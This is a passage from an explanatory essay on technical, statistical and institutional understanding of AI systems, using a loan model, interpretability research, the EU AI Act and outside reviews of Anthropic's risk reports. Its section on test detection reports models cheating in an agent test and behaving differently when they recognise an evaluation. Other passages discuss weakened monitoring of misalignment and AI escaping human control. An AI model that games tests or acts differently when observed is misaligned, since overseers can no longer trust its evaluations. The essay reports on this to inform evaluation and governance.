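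Later work has confirmed the problem in credit. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model and found that they shared eight of their top ten inputs, but owning a home, which LIME ranked first, came eleventh under SHAP. Explanations can also change with how engineers prepare the data. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested giving a model a person's age in bands instead of as an exact number. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8 per cent of cases, but in some conditions the SHAP attribution changed greatly in up to 94 per cent of cases without any change of class. The overall ranking of inputs barely changed, so the instability was in the size of the contributions.

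Some researchers have tried to reduce the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that attribution methods agree about them more often. *GRANITE* (2026) divides the possible cases into regions where inputs interact little or depend little on one another, which removes the two main causes of disagreement. Agreement alone is weak evidence of fidelity, though, because two methods can share a mistake. GRANITE has an advantage here because it addresses known causes without changing the model.

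Others doubt that there is a single right answer. Sarpong and Commey consider the question of which of two conflicting attributions is correct to be usually ill-posed, because each method is built on different requirements. They cite a proof that no method can meet even a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and they want researchers to report a method's assumptions along with its result. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, find that methods differ even in what they assume an explanation is. Some gradient methods assume that a prediction has an explanation that doesn't depend on a comparison, while Integrated Gradients, a closely related method, explains an input only relative to a reference point.

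Attributions are still useful to an engineer, who can test them. If late payments took 1.25 off the score, setting them to the average should add 1.25 back, and in the loan case it does. But this test only checks a claim about the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same predictions, using 20 datasets, and found that 76.8 per cent of the pairs differed on at least one of their three most important inputs. An engineer repairing one of those models needs the attribution for that model, but someone using it to explain why borrowers default could have got a different answer from an equally accurate model.

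### Tracing the inside of a language model

Large language models produce text one word or word fragment at a time. Beyond identifying which parts of the input influenced the output, researchers have tried to trace the steps in between. This is difficult because a single neuron, one of the network's small computing units, often responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by building a substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. The substitute imitates the original with 30 million "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, the researchers can draw a graph of how the features influenced each other. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph suggested that the model first got from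 Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They checked this in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating those for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento. They could predict the effect of an internal change, as the engineer can with the loan formula.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The work also takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, according to another Anthropic text, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

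By May 2026 Anthropic had a method for describing a language model's internal states in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports training one copy of a model to write the description and another to reconstruct the internal state from the description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description must carry much of the information in the state. The reconstructions recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the internal states. This figure measures the information preserved, and it does not mean that the researchers can explain 60 to 80 per cent of what the model does.

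The method has already helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The descriptions also contain false details, such as naming a king whom the text never mentions, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check their conclusions by other means. Editing a description to make the model rhyme with "mouse" instead of "rabbit" worked only about half the time.

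In autumn 2026 several researchers argued that individual neurons are easier to understand than most of the field had assumed. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, from the startup Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then had AI agents write short descriptions of what neurons do. Given a description, another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is easier than telling apart passages on similar subjects. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. They also found that making a model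 get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so an engineer may be able to read a fact in the network and still find it hard to correct.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Goodfire's Nick Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. This may be true without making whole models understandable. Lindsey and colleagues' most consistent finding was that even simple answers involve so many interacting parts that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe them faithfully. Knowing what each neuron does would help an engineer draw that graph, but would not make it small enough to follow.

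Two leading laboratories have meanwhile lowered their ambitions. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Anthropic's team used to aim to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write is becoming a less dependable way to catch trouble.

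### Performance ahead of insight

In June 2026, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL warned more broadly in *Science* that AI systems now help to design and refine other AI systems, in cycles that can outpace human understanding (reported in TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*). Performance may then improve while people understand less about what produces it. They add that AI agents that communicate mostly with one another could come to use language and reasoning that people can't follow.

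Horvitz and West think partial understanding of AI systems is worth having if it helps people catch risks early, and they don't ask anyone to understand every parameter. They want AI systems that contribute to their own development to produce explanations and supporting information that people can examine. They also worry that people will gradually lose interest in understanding AI.

The work on language models suggests that their warning needs some qualification. Researchers can trace more inside these models than they could in early 2025, and they now use AI agents for some of the tracing. Their understanding could still fall behind if the models change faster than it grows, and Lindsey's concern about unwritten reasoning is an example of how that might happen. Explanations that AI systems write about their own development would also need checking, since fluent descriptions of a model's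 internal state can include false claims.

### What technical documentation must contain

Engineers who did not build a system, and officials who have to inspect it, depend on what its makers wrote down. The European Union's AI Act requires such records for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Once Article 11 applies, the provider must draw up technical documentation before putting the system on the market or into service, and keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give the authorities the information they need to check this. Small companies may supply it in simplified form.

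Annex IV lists the minimum contents. The parts that bear most directly on technical understanding are:

- the system's purpose and version, and the hardware and software it works with
- how the provider developed it, including any pre-trained systems or tools from third parties
- its general logic, the main design choices and assumptions behind them, and what it is designed to optimise
- its architecture, and how its software components feed into one another
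- the training data, including where they came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them
- the specifications for input data, where appropriate
- changes made to the system during its lifetime

The annex also covers test reports, human oversight, risk management and monitoring after release, which serve other kinds of understanding. Annex XI has a separate list for general-purpose models, such as large language models.

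For the loan model, a file like this would contain the formula and the reasons for its three inputs. A specification requiring the debt share to be a fraction between 0 and 1 would help an engineer who had never seen the system find the fault that sent it as 60. For a large neural network, the provider could describe the general logic, architecture and data in full and still have nobody on staff who could trace how the network reached a particular output.

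## Statistical understanding: how well the system performs, and for whom

To judge how the loan model performs over many applicants, the auditor needs records of what borrowers later did.

### Error rates, calibration and uncertainty

Suppose the lender tests its model on 1,000 old loans, made when it lent to almost everyone who applied. For each loan, it compares what the model would have decided with whether the borrower repaid.

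| | Repaid | Defaulted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model would approve | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Model would refuse | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Total | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |

An error rate is the share of a set of cases that a system gets wrong, so it means little until the reader knows which set. The model would have refused 180 of the 810 borrowers who repaid, a false-refusal rate of 22 per cent. It would have approved 70 of the 190 who defaulted, a false-approval rate of 37 per cent. Someone who has just been refused may care more that 180 of the 300 refusals, or 60 per cent, would have been mistaken. A lender could publish the 22 per cent and a consumer group the 60 per cent, and both figures would be accurate.

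Overall accuracy is even less helpful here. The model is right in 75 per cent of cases, but approving everyone would have been right in 81 per cent. The lender still does better with the model because approving a loan that defaults costs more than rejecting one that would have been repaid. A threshold of 0.80 makes sense if a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns. If each repaid loan earns 1 unit, approving everyone would have earned 810 − 760 = 50 units, and following the model would have earned 630 − 280 = 350.

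A model is *calibrated* if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. The refused applicant had a repayment probability of 0.574, so if the model is calibrated, about 57 of every 100 applicants with that score would repay. The lender refuses all 100, including those 57. At the costs above, lending to all of them would gain 57 and lose 172, so refusing them can make business sense. But a letter telling the applicant that "our system predicts you will default" would be false, because under the model repayment is more likely than default.

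Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. One that gave every applicant a probability of 0.81 would be perfectly calibrated on these 1,000 loans, but it could not help the lender choose between applicants.

The probability of 0.574 expresses uncertainty about what one applicant will do. The auditor is also uncertain whether 57 per cent is the right figure for the group, and how uncertain depends on how many records they have. If 57 of 100 past borrowers with this score repaid, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. With only 20 borrowers, it would be about 22 points. More records would narrow the margin, but they would not make the applicant more predictable.

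The lender may also stop collecting the records it needs. Once it refuses everyone below 0.80, its own records don't show which of them would have repaid, and a test on its recent loans covers only people it approved. To keep checking predictions below 0.80, it would have to make some loans on which it expects to lose money, or find out how the applicants it refused fared with other lenders.

### Different results for different groups

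Suppose 200 of the 1,000 borrowers were under 25, and 150 of these repaid. The model might have refused 60 of those 150 (40 per cent) but only 120 of the 660 older borrowers who repaid (18 per cent). The overall false-refusal rate would still be 22 per cent.

Calibration can hide differences in the same way. Of 100 applicants with a score of 0.3, 50 might be younger people, 35 of whom would repay, and 50 might be older people, 22 of whom would. The total is 57, as the model predicts, but its estimate is much too low for the younger group and too high for the older one. An auditor therefore has to check performance separately for each group, though the margin of error grows as the groups get smaller. Equal error rates and equal calibration are both possible standards of fairness, but they can conflict.

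### Knowing how well a system works but not how

An auditor could calculate all these figures even for a neural network whose workings nobody can trace. Beisbart gives the example of AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It has predicted more than 200 million shapes, and comparisons with data suggest that a high proportion are very accurate. Beisbart thinks this record justifies believing its next prediction.

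By contrast, the engineer could not detect a change in how borrowers behave just by knowing every weight in the formula. In a recession, perhaps only 45 of every 100 applicants with a score of 0.3 would repay, but the formula would be the same.

The lender can use the figure of 57 in 100 to forecast losses, reconsider the threshold, or work out whether it would be profitable to look more closely at applicants with this score, since so many of them are good customers.

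The repayment rate is much less useful to the applicant. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes asking why a system denied someone credit, which is a question about the model, from asking why that person is not creditworthy, which is a question about the world. The repayment rate shows neither what lowered the applicant's score nor what in the applicant's life makes default more likely.

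The rate also covers people in different circumstances. Someone who earns 1,500 euros a month, spends 20 per cent of it on debt and has three late payments scores 0.3 too. If the lender also recorded why payments were late, it might put the applicant in a group with a quite different repayment rate. Even if the rate were perfectly accurate, the applicant could still ask why the lender should refuse someone who will probably repay because others with the same score will not.

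### Model cards and datasheets

People outside the lender usually have to rely on what it publishes about its tests. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2018) proposed a short standard document for publishing this information, with example cards for a model that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments. A model card has nine parts, shown here with entries that might suit the loan model.

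| Part of the card | Possible entry for the loan model |
|---|---|
| Model details | Logistic regression, version 1, with the developer's name and a contact address |
| Intended use | Personal loans; not mortgages or hiring |
| Factors | Age group, region, type of employment |
| Metrics | False-refusal rate, false-approval rate, calibration |
| Evaluation data | 1,000 loans made before the lender used the model |
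| Training data | An earlier set of the lender's loans |
| Quantitative analyses | False refusals: 40 per cent under 25, 18 per cent for older applicants |
| Ethical considerations | Late payments may reflect a bank's error |
| Caveats and recommendations | Not tested in a recession |

The quantitative analyses are the most useful part for the auditor. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explains that they should give results for each listed factor and for the intersections of those factors. A model could perform acceptably for women and for people under 25 but badly for women under 25, and a card without results for intersections would not show it.

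Test results also depend on the data behind them. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Gebru and colleagues, proposes documenting each dataset with a datasheet, which explains why someone created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it has been or could be used for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. Gebru and colleagues recommend reading the datasheet questions before collecting any data, when it is still possible to avoid problems. In the loan case, the auditor would learn from the answers about contents and collection whether the test included people whom the lender would now refuse. But datasheets have no scoring system for comparing the quality of datasets, as *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) points out.

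Many of these documents are incomplete. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. More than 90 per cent included evaluation metrics. Many also mentioned limitations, bias and safety tests, but few described them in depth. Readers could usually find a score, but often couldn't learn for whom or under what conditions the model does worse.

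Datasets are not documented much better. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) checked 25 datasets from each of four websites, including Hugging Face, and found very few with more than half of the information it looked for. According to *AdaQE-CG* (2026), more popular models and datasets tend to have fuller documentation, so users of obscure ones get less information.

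The results of standard tests, or benchmarks, often lack context too. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected published results for 635 benchmarks and found that the median benchmark had 10.7 per cent of the information needed to interpret and compare its results. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported a result. The outside evaluators supplied an average of 16.6 per cent of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and the developers supplied 0.0 per cent.

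These studies mostly cover public websites and benchmarks, so a bank's internal records may be more complete. They also measure whether information is present, not whether it is correct, so a complete card could still mislead its readers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and what others obtained in independent use.

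Model cards are harder to use for general-purpose models. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the original guidance for model cards predates these models and centres on traditional machine learning. The lender can list the intended uses of its formula and test each one, but a chatbot's developer cannot test everything people will ask it to do.

### When averages hide inconsistency

Unlike the loan formula, a large language model may give different answers to the same input, so its average accuracy may not show how often it fails on a task it usually gets right. If errors occurred at random, a model with 97 per cent accuracy would get four answers in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time.

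*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures this kind of reliability with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered them several times.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and the variants in each family of questions. Yet each of these models could answer correctly at least some of the time in every family, so most of their failures came from using an ability unreliably. Across all 18 models, the gap between a model's best and consistent performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

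The researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts, so the results probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so the results are less relevant to someone who uses a model only for text. But the difference between average and consistent performance matters for any repeated task. A lender that used a language model to read applications would need to know whether the same application could get different results on different days.

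### When a model detects a test

A test predicts performance in use only if the system behaves the same way in both. Many language models, unlike the loan formula, can distinguish a test case from a real one. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for this ability, explains that it can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

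Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 shows some evidence of the first effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test in which the model had an opportunity to cheat. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the model's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. These figures come from a single test environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

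*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) found a gap in the other direction. The study looked at how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its performance, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. This may help explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured.

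Other studies have found smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1 per cent, and another in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. To correct for the problem, auditors therefore need to know the size and direction of the effect for the model they are testing, and cannot just subtract a fixed amount from every score. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of either size or direction, although the report says that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the company's automated behavioural audits.

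*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. It also describes a possible remedy. Researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. In such cases, statistical understanding depends on some technical understanding, because the test results are informative only if someone can intervene inside the model.

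Watching systems in real use avoids some of these problems, but it is becoming harder too. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

### Whether proven reliability is enough

If a system performs well enough in good tests, perhaps nobody needs to explain its outputs. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that in medicine, proven reliability can matter more than explanation.

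London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers understand the forces on a bridge well enough to explain from theory why a design will stand, but doctors often know that a treatment works long before anyone knows why. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. Doctors have also relied on plausible theories that turned out to be false. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is this patchy, careful testing is a better basis for trust than an explanation.

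Looking inside a machine learning model would not reveal the missing causes, because the model has learned associations in its data. London applies this point to the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk. The model was correct about their chance of dying under standard care, and would have been dangerous only if used to decide who needed intensive care. London would restrict each model to the decisions for which it has been tested, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. London also calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because choosing a less accurate model for its simplicity could mean more missed diagnoses.

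Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls the reasoning behind this position a consistency argument, which holds machine learning to the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. London's reasoning gives no grounds for rejecting a simple model that is just as accurate as an opaque one.

One objection is that conditions change. A model tested in one hospital may fail in another that uses different scanners, and someone who knows only its past accuracy may not expect this. London's answer is to test models on data from varied settings, look for conditions in which they fail, and keep checking them in use. This works well when errors show up quickly, but less well when they take years to appear, as loan defaults can, because many people may be harmed before the figures change. Knowing what the model relies on could give an earlier warning.

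A doctor who knows that a model is right 95 per cent of the time still has to decide whether a particular patient is one of the exceptions. London can reply that doctors already face this problem with drugs, since their patients often differ from those in the trials, and that they rely on judgements they cannot fully explain. But a doctor who knows something unusual about a patient also needs to know whether the model has taken it into account. Even an approximate explanation may help with this. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that such explanations can make doctors and AI systems more accurate together. However, Martens and colleagues warn that a convincing explanation may lead people to follow a flawed output, so the effect of explanations on decisions also needs to be tested.

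Tests can also miss harms that nobody measured. An accurate diagnosis does not help a patient whose doctor ignores it, and doctors may be more likely to ignore a system they cannot understand. A less accurate model that they do understand could therefore lead to better health. The trials London proposes would capture the harm from ignored diagnoses, because they compare a system with standard care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. But they would still miss harm to a group whose results nobody recorded separately. An explanation might show that the model relies on something suspicious, such as a patient's postcode, and researchers would then know which groups to compare.

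The argument is harder to extend to lending. A patient and a doctor usually both want the patient to recover, so evidence that a system improves recovery gives both a reason to use it. A refused applicant and a lender want different things, so proof that the model reduces the lender's losses doesn't give the applicant a comparable reason to accept the refusal.

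## Institutional understanding: who is responsible and under which rules

Good test results would satisfy the auditor, but they would not show the ombudsman's investigator whom to question. The investigator wants to know who decided what the model should predict, who set the threshold, who approved the model, who is allowed to overrule it, who keeps the records and who hears complaints. Someone who can answer these questions has institutional understanding of the system. To get it, the investigator has to study the organisation around the model more than the model itself.

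### Who set the threshold

The lender's threshold of 0.80 suits a business for which a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, but it doesn't follow that anyone chose it for that reason. The number could have come about in several ways:

- The lender's credit committee estimated the cost of defaults, worked out the threshold and recorded its reasoning.
- The company that wrote the software supplied 0.80 as a default setting, and nobody at the lender changed it.
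- A manager raised the threshold from 0.75 to slow down lending for a few months, then forgot to lower it.

An applicant would get the same score and decision from the model in each case, so the investigator couldn't tell which case occurred by reading the formula or testing it. But responsibility depends on which it was. If the committee set the threshold, the investigator can ask for the committee's estimates. If 0.80 was a default setting, nobody may have considered whether it suited this lender's customers. If a manager forgot to lower it, the lender has been turning away people with probabilities between 0.75 and 0.80 for a reason that no longer applies. The applicant in the example, at 0.574, would have been rejected at either threshold.

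A change log might show whose account entered the number. But the log isn't part of the model, and it might identify only a technician following someone else's instructions.

Someone also chose the model's *target*, the outcome it learns to predict. "Repayment" could mean paying back the whole loan eventually, or never falling more than 90 days behind. A borrower who once paid 100 days late but cleared the debt has repaid under the first definition but not the second.

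Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, make a similar point about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. They argue that when such a system seems to decide something, it is acting on objectives, limits and permissions that people chose. They blame some of the confusion on the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers in Kant's tradition use it for a being that can give itself moral law. An organisation that blames a failure on its system's autonomy can use the philosophical meaning to avoid naming anyone responsible. The argument needs a small qualification for machine learning, because nobody directly chose the loan model's weight of −0.5 on late payments. The weight came from past data, though somebody chose those data and somebody accepted the result.

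The investigator's questions therefore call for records of a different sort from the formula or the test results.

| Question | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Who decided what the model should predict? | A design document with a dated approval |
| Who set the threshold, and why? | Committee minutes, with a change log to confirm the date |
| Who approved the model for use? | A signed approval that lists the tests considered |
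| Who may overrule a result? | A lending policy that sets the limits of each employee's authority |
| Who keeps the record of each decision? | A retention policy, and the contract with the software company |
| Who hears complaints? | A complaints procedure that names someone able to change the decision |

### How the AI Act passes information along

The EU's AI Act divides most of the responsibility for a high-risk system between the *provider*, which develops it, and the *deployer*, which uses it under its own authority. Suppose a software company built the loan model from the lender's past loans and sold it to the lender. The software company is then the provider and the lender is the deployer. A lender that built its own model would be both. The example assumes that a formula this simple counts as an AI system under the Act, which a lawyer might dispute.

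The provider keeps the technical file that Annex IV requires for the authorities, so the lender may never see it. The lender receives the instructions for use under Article 13, the current text of which is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The instructions must identify the provider and describe the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm, and the arrangements for human oversight. Where appropriate, they also cover performance for particular groups, the input data required, how to interpret the output, and how to collect and store logs. The lender would learn from good instructions that the debt share must be a fraction, and that the model makes more false refusals among borrowers under 25.

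Article 26 then requires the lender to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for the job. This partly settles who may overrule the model, since the lender has to give somebody that role. The lender must also monitor the system, tell the provider and the authorities about serious risks, and inform applicants that it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only those under its control. Banks keep them as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

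Under *Article 86* of the EU AI Act, a person can ask a deployer to explain a decision based on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must also consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, except for critical infrastructure, and it applies whether or not an employee took part in the decision. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Other laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, for example through the access rights in data-protection law.

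The applicant therefore deals with the lender and has no claim against the software company under this article. To explain the system's role, the lender would have to say whether the score alone determined the decision or a loan officer reviewed it. This institutional information could help someone decide whether to ask for a review. But the lender could probably meet its duty without saying who set the threshold, because the article requires an explanation of the decision and the procedure, not of how the lender adopted its rules.

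### When the duties apply

All three articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable shortly before that date. Its recitals attribute the change to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

| Article | Who must inform whom | Applies from |
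|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider informs the deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | The deployer informs affected people, the provider and the authorities | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | The deployer explains a decision to an affected person who asks | 2 August 2026 |

The dates for Articles 13 and 26 are those for Annex III systems, such as credit scoring. The amended Article 113 postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain both articles. Article 86 keeps the general date because it is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections. The law firm Steptoe agrees, writing in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the amendments leave the dates of other obligations unchanged.

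Article 86, which gives refused applicants a right to an explanation, has been in force since August 2026, but on a literal reading it does not yet bind any private lender. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already on the market or in service before Chapter III's date of application only if the design changes significantly from that date onwards. For credit scoring, that date appears to be 2 December 2027, and every system in use today came into service before it. A lender that never significantly changes its model might never owe an explanation under Article 86.

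A court could read Article 111(2) more narrowly, since its main purpose is presumably to spare companies from redesigning existing systems, and explaining a refusal does not require a redesign. But the exemption covers "this Regulation", not just Chapter III, which favours the literal reading. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities have longer to comply, but must do so by 2 August 2030 in any case. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives the same date.

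If a court did apply Article 86 now, lenders would owe explanations 16 months before their suppliers had to give them instructions for use.

### A duty to explain without the evidence

Even after December 2027, a lender that has to explain a refusal may lack the evidence to do so. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Jankov and Piernot (2026) describe this as a gap between legal duty and technical visibility. They think EU law is getting better at establishing which organisation is responsible for a decision. It is harder to establish how the decision came about, because it usually results from a chain of several models, data suppliers, outside services, company policies and employees. Different companies may control different links, and possibly none of them has the whole record.

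Jankov and Piernot report that businesses that connect their software to an AI service often log inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, settings, thresholds or any later processing. Suppliers also update or replace the models they host, so a system that passed its tests in spring may behave differently in autumn. Without version records, nobody may be able to tell which configuration produced a disputed result.

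The loan formula shows how a missing version number can harm an applicant. Suppose the lender's log contains only the three inputs and the word "refused". The software company changed the weight on late payments from −0.25 to −0.5 around the time of the application, and nobody recorded the exact date.

| | Old weight (−0.25) | New weight (−0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Score with three late payments | 1.05, refused | 0.3, refused |
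| Score with one late payment | 1.55, approved | 1.3, refused |

The log is consistent with both versions. Even though the lender has published its current formula and answers honestly, it cannot tell the applicant whether the application would have passed with only one late payment, or by how much it failed.

Article 13 only partly closes this gap. Instructions for use describe a system in general, and the provider writes them before anyone applies for a loan. An explanation under Article 86 concerns a particular decision, so the lender has to combine the instructions with a record of the case. The duty in Article 26 to keep logs helps, but it covers only logs under the lender's control. If the software company holds the version history, the lender needs a contract that entitles it to a copy.

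The lender can remedy this gap without waiting for progress in interpreting neural networks. It can store the model version, weights, threshold and any human intervention with each decision, and can refuse to buy systems that don't allow this. A language model would need a longer record, including the prompt and any documents it retrieved. This record would show what the system received and which version responded, but not how the network produced its response from that input.

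### What outside reviewers can see

An outsider who wants more than an organisation's own account usually needs its cooperation. Anthropic has given some cooperation to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the dangers of its own models. In the section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low. The public version of the report omits some material that is in the internal version.

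*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. The reviewers used only the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but none of its conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities, not the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could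 have overestimated the monitoring without being able to tell.

The review is good evidence about the quality of Anthropic's argument, but weaker evidence about whether the report's facts were complete, because the reviewers had no other source to check them against.

METR had more access for two publications in November about AI systems that speed up AI research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the private report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the company's published judgement would have had little basis for questioning whether the models were still below that threshold.

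Although the reviewers had more access, the public did not see more evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help other developers move faster. The agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but still have to take METR's judgement on trust.

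Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that such trust is enough. She worries that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements whose basis is hidden. An accountant can compare a company's books with accounting rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and AI companies don't make standardised claims that a reviewer could verify. This is a good reason to publish more evidence, because other researchers could then test the methods as well as the conclusions. Confidential reviews can still be useful, however, since METR's led it to doubts about the monitoring that the public report alone did not support.

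### How much AI developers disclose

A lender that builds its system on a large language model depends on that model's developer for part of the record. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures how much developers disclose about their foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton produce the index, most recently in December 2025.

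The researchers scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which cover the data and other resources behind a model, the model itself, and what happens after release. Seven companies submitted reports on their own disclosures at the researchers' request. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, from public information, and used an AI agent to search for anything they had missed. Only 30 per cent of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent in 2024.

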